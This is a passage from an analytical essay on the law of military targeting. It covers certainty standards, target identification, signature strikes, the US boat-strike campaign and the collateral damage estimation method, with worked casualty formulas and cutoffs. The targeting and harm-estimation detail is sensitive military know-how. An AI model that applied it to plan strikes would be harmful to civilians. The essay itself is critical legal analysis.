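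Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, whom the article quotes, dislikes the phrase "reasonable certainty" because it suggests a fixed amount of evidence. For a high headquarters with ample surveillance and time, Merriam writes, "reasonableness may very well approach certainty". For a small unit that must decide quickly with little information, reasonableness "requires much less". The ICRC similarly advises that the required certainty depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacking force or to civilians.

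Corn, who proposed borrowing the graded standards of police law, agrees that the standard should vary but wants it to be more definite. He would specify, for each type of situation, the "quantum of information" that makes a decision to attack reasonable. For an attack on irregular fighters outside an area of active combat, he would set it very high.

One of Schmitt's examples shows how the scale works. A person standing near a road with digging tools may be about to bury a bomb, or may be a farmer on the way to work. Suppose the road is empty and the Reaper crew watching has hours of fuel left. The crew can watch whether the person buries anything, ask local troops about roadworks and follow the person home. Nobody is in danger in the meantime, so it would be unreasonable to strike on the evidence of the tools alone.

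Now suppose a convoy will reach the spot in five minutes. The crew is still safe, but the soldiers in the convoy are not, and the danger to them can justify acting on less evidence. But if a radio call can stop the convoy, the urgency disappears and the crew should keep watching.

A platoon under fire has far fewer options. If shots come from a window and a soldier sees a figure there with a long object, waiting for a better view could get people killed, so the soldier may reasonably fire without knowing who the figure is. But the shots are not evidence against somebody running from the house next door, and the doubt rule still protects that person.

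A drone crew called to help the platoon has to work at the platoon's pace, but it has a camera that the platoon lacks. Taking a few seconds to check whether the people in the courtyard are children may well be feasible. The pilot of a small FPV drone also has live video, but only minutes of battery, which limits how much the pilot can check. Losing a cheap drone matters little, though, so a low battery is a poor reason to attack someone unidentified.

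### Whether a flexible standard guides decisions or excuses them

Under the sliding scale, a commander with more time and less danger should demand better evidence. But the scale does not specify how sure the commander must be before firing, so one officer might fire when 70% sure and another wait for 95%, and each could say that the circumstances made the choice reasonable.

The scale can also mislead if a shortage of information counts as a reason to accept more risk. Time to keep watching and danger to friendly troops are good reasons to move the threshold, because they change the value of waiting. But if a commander has only one blurred camera, no better picture is available and nobody is in danger, the commander just knows less and should hold fire. Merriam's contrast between a headquarters and a small unit combines poor information with urgent danger, since small units in combat tend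 to face both, but only the danger justifies a lower standard.

Schmitt and Schauss would also let an attacker accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. The attacker should first discount that value for the chance that the identification is wrong, that the weapon will miss or fail, and that destroying the target will not have the desired effect. If the chances of success at these three stages are 80%, 90% and 50%, the expected advantage is 36% of the full value (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). Attackers who did this honestly would often find that a "high-value" target was worth less than they had assumed.

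Even so, a large enough military advantage could outweigh a strong probability that the person is a civilian, reasoning that Haque condemns. The minimum level of certainty that Schmitt, Hathaway and Lederman proposed in 2016 would prevent this, however large the advantage. The 2023 Manual sets only a weak minimum by ruling out speculation.

Voss describes two opposite fears about the new text. Commanders may be too afraid of the vague standard to act, or they may exploit it because no court is likely to test their good faith. Voss also reports Corn's worry that the presumption may have little force if "good faith" requires only a sincere belief that the target was lawful, or if it leaves commanders very wide discretion. Voss reads "good faith" as requiring that the belief also be reasonable. This reading is much better, because without that requirement the least careful commanders could defend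 themselves most easily.

Before a strike, doubt protects the potential target, but in a later criminal trial, doubt about what the attacker knew helps the accused, because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. An acquittal therefore does not show that the attacker was right to fire.

Most strikes never reach a court, and outsiders seldom see the information the commander had. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes this, and without the strike files the public cannot easily tell who is right. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is poorly suited to showing the public quickly whether an attack that killed civilians was legal.

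*It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* (Andresen 2025) traces the problem to the law's design. The law's drafters were not thinking of wars in which states rely heavily on air power against enemies who are hard to tell from civilians, and they repeatedly acknowledged this limit during the negotiations. On this view, attackers could follow the rules quite faithfully and still kill many civilians.

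It is often easier to judge whether an attacker verified a target than whether the attacker was certain enough. In early 2026 an American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 100 children. The New York Times reported that military investigators blamed outdated data in their preliminary findings. Amnesty International argues that relying on such data would seriously violate the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. An investigator can assess that argument by checking when someone last reviewed the target and whether newer images were available, without establishing how sure the commander felt.

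Proving a crime is harder. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, but Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

Governments can make the flexible standard harder to abuse by deciding more of what it requires before an attack. Merriam's objection to a fixed quantity of evidence is strong for a platoon under fire, but much weaker for a planned drone strike, where staff have time to apply a written test. Corn's approach is better for those strikes. The two-source rule in the leaked Pentagon study was a crude test of this kind. Analysts could satisfy it with sources that were not really independent, but a reviewer could see from the file what they had relied on.

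## Identifying the target

In an instruction quoted in Time's *The Rules of Drone Warfare*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff define positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that "a functionally and geospatially defined object of attack" is a lawful target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. Before firing, people must therefore establish what the object is, exactly where it is, and why they may lawfully attack it.

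Defining an object functionally means establishing what people are using it for. A school may hold pupils or soldiers, and the instruction makes commanders responsible for working out which from current intelligence. Defining it geospatially means fixing its position and boundaries. The instruction demands the same accuracy for places on the no-strike list, which makes sense, since a crew cannot avoid a clinic if its map shows the building in the wrong street. Blank (2013), in *Extending Positive Identification from Persons to Places*, notes that forces in Afghanistan had to identify places as well as people because they wanted both to target Taliban and al-Qaeda operatives and to destroy the infrastructure behind attacks.

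In air defence, "positive identification" has a narrower meaning. *Positive Identification*, a glossary entry on C-UAS Hub, a site about countering drones, quotes US Army doctrine that bases it on physical characteristics such as an aircraft's appearance and electronic signals. These may be nearly enough to identify a bomber as a target, because civilians do not fly bombers. But a man in a field has no such distinguishing features, so a drone crew can describe him accurately and still not know whether it is allowed to kill him.

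### Identity, status and location

An officer who reports having "identified" someone may mean that this is the named person, that this person is a lawful target, or that this person is at this spot now. Any one of these claims can be wrong even if the other two are right.

| What is wrong | What is still right | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The man on the list is a fighter, and the crew is watching the spot it means to watch | Somebody else is carrying the fighter's phone |
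| Status | The crew has found the man on the list | A false tip put him on the list |
| Location | He is a fighter, and analysts recognised him correctly | He left by a back door before the missile arrived |

In Kabul in 2021, American crews watched a car for hours and knew where its driver was throughout, but they did not realise that he was an aid worker.

These errors accumulate. The commander in an earlier example had an 86% chance of being right about both identity and status. If there is also a 5% chance that the man has left the building, and the judgements are independent, the chance that a strike would hit a lawful target falls to about 81%.

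Mistaken identification seems to be the main reason air attacks kill the wrong people. Gregory McNeal, a law professor whose work The Intercept quotes in its account of the leaked Pentagon study, found that it caused 70% of the cases of collateral damage in Iraq and Afghanistan. More accurate missiles would not have prevented those deaths. But the figure does not show which of the three claims failed, and outsiders can seldom find out. A strike in Yemen in September 2012 killed 12 civilians, including three children and a pregnant woman, and no alleged militants. Yemen's government paid restitution, but the United States never explained what had gone wrong.

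### What each kind of evidence can show

The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* says that an analyst reaches reasonable certainty by combining several sources. This works best when one source fills a gap that another leaves.

| Evidence | Who is it? | Why a lawful target? | Where now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Seldom, without a description from elsewhere | Only if the person is visibly fighting or preparing to | Yes, while in view |
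| Intercepted signals | Identify a device, and sometimes a voice | The content may reveal a role or a plan | Locate the device, not its owner |
| Informants | Can put a name to a face | Can explain what someone does, truthfully or not | Soon out of date |
| Pattern of life | Can support or undermine an identification | Suggestive, but often has an innocent explanation | Helps to predict movements |

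Even people who have worked with drone video disagree about how much it shows. Heather Linebaugh, who analysed it for the US Air Force from 2009 to 2012, wrote that it was too poor to show for certain whether someone had a weapon, even on a clear day in perfect light. Analysts would ask whether the object might be a shovel. This is hard to reconcile with Clausen's more favourable account of what analysts can make out. Today's cameras may well be sharper, but even a picture clear enough to identify a rifle would not show why the man is carrying it.

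A drone's camera cannot see through a roof. In January 2015 a CIA drone strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, after what the White House called "near continuous surveillance". Operators can count the people who enter and leave a building, but they can easily miss a prisoner locked inside before surveillance began.

Signals can reveal things that cameras cannot, such as an order to carry out an attack, but it is hard to reliably connect a message or phone to a particular person on the ground. Marchant traces several mistaken attacks, directly or indirectly, to relying too heavily on advanced technology to find and target individuals.

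An informant may be the only source who knows why someone matters, but may also be mistaken or acting on a grudge. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. Video from the aircraft showed people around the tankers but not who they were, and an informant said they were all insurgents. Many of the dead were civilians. The video matched the informant's account of the tankers and the crowd, which may have made the claim that everyone there was an insurgent seem more reliable than it was.

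Pattern of life, the record of a routine built up by prolonged observation, often connects the other evidence. Mark McCurley, a retired Air Force drone pilot, told USA TODAY that it was essential to showing that an attack was legally justified, and that in the years after 2001 the military put great effort into verifying a target's "identity and intent" (*Loose cartel ties justified first boat strike, official told lawmakers*, 2025). A routine can link a person to a house or a vehicle and show when the neighbours are out, but intent is much harder to observe. A man who visits the same house every evening may be reporting to a commander or looking after his mother. Analysts also need to know how the neighbours behave so they can tell whether the suspect's routine is unusual.

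### When continuous tracking breaks

Once analysts have recognised someone, the crew usually preserves the identification by keeping that person in view. If the crew loses sight of the person, the earlier evidence may not apply to whoever is on the screen afterwards. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes this problem for tracked objects in general, both when a track has gaps and when two tracks run close together. The most informative evidence, such as a good image, tends to be scarce or late, so analysts may not know which of several objects it describes.

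Suppose analysts are 98% sure that the man getting into a white car is the one they want. The car passes under a motorway bridge at the same time as another of the same model, and the crew cannot tell which is which when the cars come out. If the crew follows one of them, the chance that the wanted man is inside has fallen to 49%. A log entry of "positively identified" would have been accurate when it was made but would now be badly misleading.

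Even short gaps in surveillance matter, such as when a cloud blocks the view, the camera turns away, or one aircraft hands over to another. If a crew is 90% sure that it has picked up the right vehicle after each of five gaps, it can be only about 59% sure at the end. How much certainty the crew loses with each gap depends on the surroundings. A lone car on a desert road is almost certainly the same car when the cloud clears, but a man who walks into a covered market could be any of dozens who walk out.

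If the crew loses sight of a suspect's car, watching for longer afterwards does not by itself show that it is following the same car. The crew needs something that distinguishes the suspect's car from others it could be confused with, such as a dented door noticed before losing sight of it. If the car then drives to the suspect's home, that is also good evidence, unless one of the other cars belongs to a neighbour.

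### Names, membership and conduct

How much of this evidence a strike requires depends on why the target was chosen. An attack on a named person requires all three claims to be true. It usually allows time for review, and afterwards somebody can check whether the right person died. But if the case for listing the name was wrong, the crew is unlikely to discover the mistake, since its task is to match a person to the list.

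In an armed conflict, forces may also attack members of an organised armed group because of their membership, without knowing their names or waiting for them to attack. The group must be organised to fight. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* gives the example of Hamas, which governed Gaza and also had an armed wing, the al-Qassam Brigades. Israel could lawfully target members of the Brigades but not officials in Hamas's civil administration, so evidence that someone belonged to Hamas would not have been enough to justify a strike.

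A third possibility is to attack people for what they are doing. A crew that sees someone firing a mortar at troops does not need to know that person's name. But the law limits how remote from the fighting the conduct can be. According to Just Security, experts convened by the ICRC agreed that a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The truck going to the port is still a lawful target, but an attacker must count the driver's probable death as harm to a civilian. In 2016 the US Department of Defense likewise concluded that the drivers who took the Islamic State's oil to market were civilians. Outside armed conflict, conduct that threatens life is the only ground for killing.

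### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who the targets are and infers from their behaviour that they are fighters. This behaviour, the signature, is evidence of membership in an armed group or of hostile conduct, not a separate legal ground for attack.

In 2012 American officials said that President Barack Obama had approved strikes on unidentified people in Yemen. They called these "terror attack disruption strikes" and said they were more constrained than the CIA's signature strikes in Pakistan. It is not known how many were carried out. The leaked Pentagon study listed 16 authorised targets in Yemen at the end of June 2012, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 54 drone strikes and other attacks there in 2011 and 2012, which killed at least 293 people, 55 of them civilians. Strikes on unidentified people may explain part of the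 difference, but the CIA reportedly had its own list, and attacks on listed people also killed others. In April 2012, for example, a failed strike on an alleged al-Qaeda member killed two other people.

The case for signature strikes starts from ordinary warfare, in which soldiers have always attacked enemies whose names they did not know. The law does not require them to know. Members of groups like al-Qaeda wear no uniform, so their behaviour may be the only sign that they are members. If forces could attack only people they had identified by name, they would have to leave most of an armed group alone, including a team on its way to plant a bomb. This argument is convincing when the signature is an act such as launching rockets.

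A signature is much weaker evidence that someone is a fighter when it consists of a few armed men travelling together in a country where many ordinary men carry rifles. In the hypothetical district described earlier, only one civilian in twenty matched the signature, yet a person who matched it had just a 28% chance of being a fighter. Under the doubt rule, someone whose behaviour leaves that much doubt counts as a civilian.

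Signature strikes also make it hard to learn from mistakes. Investigators can check whether a strike on a named man killed him, but after a strike on an unnamed group they have no name to check. If officials then record everyone who matched the signature as a militant, the campaign will look accurate however many civilians it killed. A force could test a signature in advance by applying it to old video of people whose identities later became known and counting how many civilians matched. No government appears to have published such a test.

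### The boat strikes

Since 2 September 2025 the United States has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. The strike on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd it had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports that another followed on 5 December, by which time the campaign had killed at least 248 people.

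The most detailed accounts are of the first strike, which killed 11 people. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) describes the aircraft as a secret special operations plane with its munitions hidden inside the fuselage. It had no visible military markings, according to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026). Neither account calls it a drone, and for most later strikes the public record does not show whether the aircraft had a pilot on board. Identifying the target was much the same task as in a drone strike. Officers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, watched live video and, officials said, could see the men clearly.

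It is less clear what they knew about those men. In October 2025 Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said Pentagon officials had told her that they did not need to positively identify the people on a boat, only to show a connection to a group on the government's list of "designated terrorist organizations" or to an affiliate. In December the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said, "Our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are." The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) reports both statements.

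Two days after Wilson spoke, Admiral Frank Bradley, who had commanded the first strike, briefed lawmakers in private. He said that intelligence officials had confirmed the identities of all 11 people and that all were on an approved target list, according to an NBC News report summarised in The Independent's *Admiral tells lawmakers that all 11 people on alleged drug boat*. Two people with knowledge of the briefing told USA TODAY that the justification for targeting them was that some had been in contact with cartel members. Contact is weak evidence of membership, since a cartel member's mechanic or cousin may also be in frequent contact with him.

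Former officials doubted that the military could have known so much. James Saenz, who worked on counternarcotics policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, said that in his time it would have taken "significant effort and a lot of time" to learn a crew's identities with confidence. He added that the people on such boats were usually low-level. The Intercept (2026) later reported that the dead had links to the drug trade at the lowest level.

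In June 2026, Turse reported that a senior Joint Staff officer had told lawmakers in a closed briefing that some of the 11 may have been victims of human trafficking. That would explain why a smuggling boat had so many people on it, but it is very hard to reconcile with Bradley's account. If some of them were trafficking victims, either the military did not know who they were, or it had knowingly put them on a list of terrorists.

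Public announcements tend to describe the boat and leave readers to infer who was aboard. After the strike on 30 November 2026, U.S. Southern Command said that "confirmed intelligence" had revealed the vessel's involvement in trafficking and that it was on an established smuggling route. It called the six dead "narco-terrorists" but gave no names or nationalities. A fast boat on a known route is a signature of smuggling. Even if that signature were always accurate, it would establish only that the people aboard were smugglers, and the government would still have to show that smugglers are lawful targets.

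The government has also not shown that the boats carried drugs. Bradley gave lawmakers no documents proving that the first boat did, and further strikes sank its wreckage. The Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group, makes the same complaint about the whole campaign and adds that many of the dead remain unidentified (WOLA, 2026). In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Southern Command says its strikes are "deliberate, lawful, and precise" and aimed at "narco-terrorists and their enablers".

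Official casualty figures do not help settle the matter. By December 2025, according to U.S. Southern Command, the Pentagon was reporting 82 "narco-terrorists" killed in 21 strikes, roughly everyone known to have died. Turse (2026) reports in *Total Whitewash* that the Pentagon's August 2026 report on civilian casualties counted no civilians among the dead. If being on the boat is enough to classify someone as a narco-terrorist, the Pentagon could hardly have counted any civilians.

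The target was uncertain in the follow-up strike on 2 September, which killed two survivors about 40 minutes after the first strike. Two officials suggested that the real targets might have been the cargo and the disabled boat, according to The Nightly's *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors*. Bradley told lawmakers that the drugs had not been destroyed, but also that the two men were on the target list and had not surrendered. One of the officials said the military had intercepted radio communications from a survivor. Lillis, Bertrand and Britzky reported for CNN that Bradley later said neither man appeared to have a radio. If there was a message, somebody may have attributed it to the wrong person.

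### Whether the law of war applied to the boats

The Trump administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and may therefore kill their members as it would enemy fighters. Lawfare notes that the administration has not published the list of groups involved. The main legal opinion is also secret, and WOLA's *Killing Spree* dates it to 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike.

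Just Security's lawyers reject the claim outright. A conflict between a state and an armed group requires sustained, intense violence and a group organised to fight by military means. Here only the United States has used military force. A few of the groups, such as the ELN in Colombia, may be organised enough, but they are not fighting the United States, and smuggling is a crime, not an attack. Human rights law therefore applies, and the first boat posed nothing like the threat to life which that law requires to justify killing. According to CNN's report on KION, the boat had turned back before the strike, apparently because the people on board had seen the aircraft. Bradley said it had been due to meet a larger vessel bound for Suriname.

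The administration's position has problems even if the law of war applies. Government sources told The Intercept (2025) that the Justice Department treats the drugs as the lawful target, because selling them pays for the cartels' side of the conflict. On that theory, the crew would be like the driver of the ammunition truck bound for the port, whose death the attacker must count as civilian harm. A later Justice Department memo goes further and counts "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as direct participation in hostilities. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* disputes this reading, which is close to the one Voss feared would make oil refinery workers targets.

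Executive Functions' *A Dishonorable Strike* concedes that one might "possibly" stretch the laws of war to cover the boat strikes. Representative Rick Crawford, a Republican, told The Washington Times (2025) that American forces had carried out "identical strikes for years" against terrorists while today's critics stayed silent. The comparison is fair on identification, because the earlier campaigns also killed people whose names nobody knew. But al-Qaeda had attacked the United States, and Congress had authorised force against those responsible, whereas it has not approved the boat strikes.

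Two people survived another of the attacks, and the United States neither held nor tried them. Jacobs told CNN, in remarks reported by Raw Story, that this was partly because the government could not meet the burden of evidence. The government was therefore prepared to kill these people on evidence that it did not think would justify imprisoning them. This does not prove them innocent, because criminal courts require a high standard of proof and prosecutors may be unable to use secret intelligence.

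In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened a review of U.S. military boat strikes in Latin America. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) states that the review will determine whether staff followed the military's six-phase targeting process. PBS's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) describes that process as starting with the commander's intent, then moving to target development and later phases. The reviewers could find that staff completed every phase and still not decide whether the people on the boats were lawful targets.

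## Estimating harm to bystanders

Even when a crew has found the right man, other people may be in the house with him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the fullest public account of how American forces forecast the harm to them. Defense Daily reports that a later version is classified, so some details may have changed. The military generally treats a weapon fired from a drone like one fired from any other aircraft, according to a Pentagon letter in *Manes Declaration Exhibits* (2010).

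Staff must answer five questions in order:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

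The analyst who makes the estimate confirms that somebody has identified the target, but is not responsible for identifying it.

### The no-strike list

Each regional command keeps a list of places that its forces may not attack. Its core is the most sensitive places, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Homes, markets and ordinary power stations belong to a second category, which a command need not list in full but analysts must still count in the estimate.

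A school can lose its protection if fighters store weapons there. Normally only the head of the regional command, or an officer that commander designates, may then remove it from the no-strike list, and staff must record when and why. Exceptions apply to troops under fire from the building and to urgent strikes when intelligence confirms its military use. Adding a place is easier, since a command can list a suspected clinic at once and verify it later.

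The list does not forbid attacks near a protected place. A weapons store next to a clinic is still a lawful target, but staff have to estimate the harm to the clinic.

These estimates depend on up-to-date information. The images behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander allows it and intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. But this rule sets no schedule for updating the underlying intelligence databases. The outdated data behind the strike on the school in Minab included satellite images, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal review that the Pentagon had not released.

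### Five levels of analysis

Analysts draw a circle around the aim point, or a band around the outline of the building, and look for anything civilian inside it. If they find nothing, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise they go on to the next level, which usually gives a smaller danger area in return for tighter restrictions on the attack. For guided weapons, the levels are as follows:

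| Level | What analysts consider | Restrictions if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the American arsenal | None on tactics |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The strength of nearby buildings, assuming that civilians are indoors | The warhead must usually burst underground or inside the target |
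| 5 | The probable number of casualties | The earlier restrictions, and sometimes a time of day |

Some targets always need a casualty count, including any building that fighters share with civilians.

Bystanders may be hurt even when the estimate is "low". At the first three levels, analysts accept a risk of just under 10% that somebody standing in the open will be seriously wounded. If 20 people stood just outside the danger area, each with a 5% chance of a serious wound, on average one would be seriously wounded.

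The radius includes an allowance for misses, which combines how far the weapon may land from its aim point with how far the target's recorded position may be wrong. Each distance is large enough to cover 90% of cases. If they are 6 and 8 metres, the combined error is 10 metres (√(6² + 8²)).

Analysts can often reduce the danger by changing the weapon or how the crew uses it. With a delayed fuse, the warhead enters the ground or the building before it bursts, which contains most of the fragments but can throw up dangerous debris. An air burst does less damage to nearby buildings but is worse for anyone outdoors. Most of the lethal effects go forward along the weapon's path, so firing parallel to a neighbouring clinic, or away from it, is safer than firing towards it. Moving the aim point to the far side of the target may also help. Any of these changes can make the attack less likely to succeed,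 and sometimes the crew cannot fly the recommended approach.

If the target is moving, analysts also have to predict where it will be when the missile lands. A car at 60 km/h travels about 420 metres during a 25-second flight. One solution is to mark the danger area around each civilian building along the road beforehand, so that the crew fires only if it expects the car to be outside these areas when the missile lands.

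When there is no time for the full analysis, an air controller or the aircrew can make a quick estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk.

### A house by day and by night

At Level 5, analysts make this calculation for each building that the weapon would affect:

Casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

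The casualty factor is 1 for anyone who is outdoors, in the inner half of the danger radius, or in a target that fighters share with civilians. It is 0.25 for people in other buildings that only the outer half of the radius reaches. Analysts take the number of people from tables of typical occupancy unless they have better information.

Suppose fighters run a radio post from a two-storey house where a family also lives. The house has 2,000 square feet of floor space, and the outer half of the danger radius covers 500 square feet of the house next door. This example uses invented occupancy figures of 1.5 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 4 by night.

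| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target house | 2,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| House next door | 500 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total, rounded up | | | 4 | 9 |

The local commander can approve the strike only if the expected number of civilian deaths does not exceed a limit called the casualty cutoff. Above it, the decision goes to a higher authority. (The American worksheet counts casualties, without separating the dead from the wounded.) If the cutoff is 5, the commander may approve the strike by day but not at night, and analysts mark the estimate "day attack only". Under the 2015 rules, a night strike would need approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the decision. If the cutoff were zero, even an estimate of 0.1 would require higher approval, because analysts round it to 1.

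A drone crew that has watched the house can replace the typical figures with a count. The crew might find that the family is out all morning but a dozen children come for lessons at three o'clock. Analysts would then rule out an attack during the lessons. The count is valid only while surveillance continues, and it can miss people who never come outside, like the two hostages killed in the 2015 strike in Pakistan.

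### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate includes passing cars and pedestrians only if analysts can predict that they will be there. It assumes that the weapon works properly, and it excludes secondary explosions. If the fighters in the example kept ammunition in the cellar, an estimate of 4 could be far too low. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also admit that nobody had worked out the effects of blast debris, although forces had seen that it was a significant hazard.

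The most serious omission is the possibility of striking the wrong target. According to a footnote to the instruction, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentification. Suppose a car carrying three supposed fighters is on an empty road, so the estimate of civilian casualties is zero. If there is a 15% chance that it is the wrong car and all three people are civilians, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.45. A hundred such strikes would kill about 45 civilians, even though the estimate for each strike was zero.

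A cutoff can also make the estimates for approved strikes too low, even if analysts are right on average. For example, ten houses might each hold six civilians, with analysts estimating four for half of the houses and eight for the other half. With a cutoff of five, the local commander could approve only the strikes with an estimate of four. Each of those strikes would endanger six people, 50% more than estimated.

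On the other hand, the American occupancy tables use maximum densities, which should make many estimates too high. Defense Daily quotes an argument that correcting the model could remove false concerns about some attacks and reveal the danger of others. The Pentagon told the publication that its process was rigorous and that it already updated the method using analysis of past strikes.

Outsiders can't easily check the method's accuracy, because governments rarely publish their estimates. One exception is a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, during the campaign against the Islamic State. A military investigation found that the strike had exceeded its cutoff of zero, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. By contrast, the 2022 drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri apparently harmed no civilians. President Biden had asked about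 the risk before approving the strike, as Margulies (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. These two cases are too few to show how accurate the method usually is.

The Pentagon publishes some totals of civilian deaths after the fact. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Without the forecasts for the same strikes, readers cannot use that figure to judge how accurate the estimates were.

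Recent cuts are unlikely to improve estimates of harm to bystanders. In 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations, Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The Pentagon also scrapped a records database, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

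### From the estimate to proportionality

The legal judgement of proportionality weighs the estimate against the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander expects. Four civilian casualties may not be excessive if the radio post in the example is directing an attack on a town that night, but they almost certainly are if it is a spare transmitter that the enemy can replace in an hour. Both strikes would be below a cutoff of 5, so the local commander could approve either, even though the second would almost certainly be unlawful. Conversely, a strike above the cutoff may be lawful if the advantage is great enough.

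Even a proportionate attack may break the duty to take precautions. If the family goes out every morning and nothing would be lost by waiting, the commander must wait. In *On Target* (2014), Schmitt and Widmar treat incidental harm as one of five elements of an attack, along with the target, the weapon, the location, and the way forces carry out the attack. An attack must comply with the rules on all five.

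This judgement should also account for uncertainty about the number of bystanders. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a tendency to count harm only once it is "certain enough". A commander who did this could badly underestimate the risk. If there is a 10% chance that 30 people are sheltering in the cellar, the expected number at risk is three, but the commander would count none.

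The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that their method does not change anyone's legal obligations and should not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. The French forces' doctrine centre similarly presents its method as an aid to decisions "rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014).

### Cutoffs in different wars

Few cutoffs for harm to bystanders are public, and most of those became known through leaks and interviews. In 2015, American planners told David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, that it could take more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved. Deptula blames restrictions that ruled out some attacks unless it was completely certain that they would cause no collateral damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

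That autumn, the Pentagon let the general in charge of the campaign approve some strikes that had previously gone to a higher headquarters, according to the Military Times report *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Six officials described a sliding scale, based on the target's value and location, for how many civilians a strike could put at risk. The number could be higher if the strike would stop the Islamic State from causing greater harm. The scale brought the referral rule closer to proportionality but made the limit harder for outsiders to check.

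American doctrine dropped the cutoff in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon said its estimation process was enough without one. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing that a cutoff forces commanders to discuss, before a campaign begins, how much civilian harm is acceptable. That is a good reason to have one, provided commanders do not treat every strike below it as already justified.

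Israel's reported limit after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was much higher. That afternoon, military leaders let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The targets could include ordinary fighters at home with their families. Under that order, an officer could have approved the strike on the example house by day or night. The comparison is rough because endangering 20 people does not mean expecting 20 casualties.

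Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* reports that the Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently acted within the law. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the strikes were lawful. A strike that endangers 20 people can be disproportionate even if the rules permit it, and it is hard to see how killing one ordinary fighter could often justify that much harm.

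According to Nukta, the investigation also reported that officers relied on a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. Any model based on normal occupancy would have been unreliable in Gaza, where the war displaced most of the population. A house that usually held six people might have been empty or sheltering three families.

Israel also had a daily limit on the danger to civilians, which it later removed. Ynet reports that Schmitt told the investigation officers might have treated it as a quota. But removing it left no overall limit, so fifty strikes in a day, each endangering 20 people, would put 1,000 at risk without any strike exceeding the limit for a single strike.

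Warnings can reduce the number of people at risk. Before attacking the house of a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander in 2014, Israeli forces telephoned the neighbours and used a "roof knock", a small warning strike on the roof, according to Ynet.

*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in Gaza that each killed at least 15 people. The death tolls of these strikes don't show how many deaths the officers who approved them expected. Some officers may have knowingly accepted a high toll, while others may have relied on an estimate that was far too low.

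## From the crew's recommendation to weapon release

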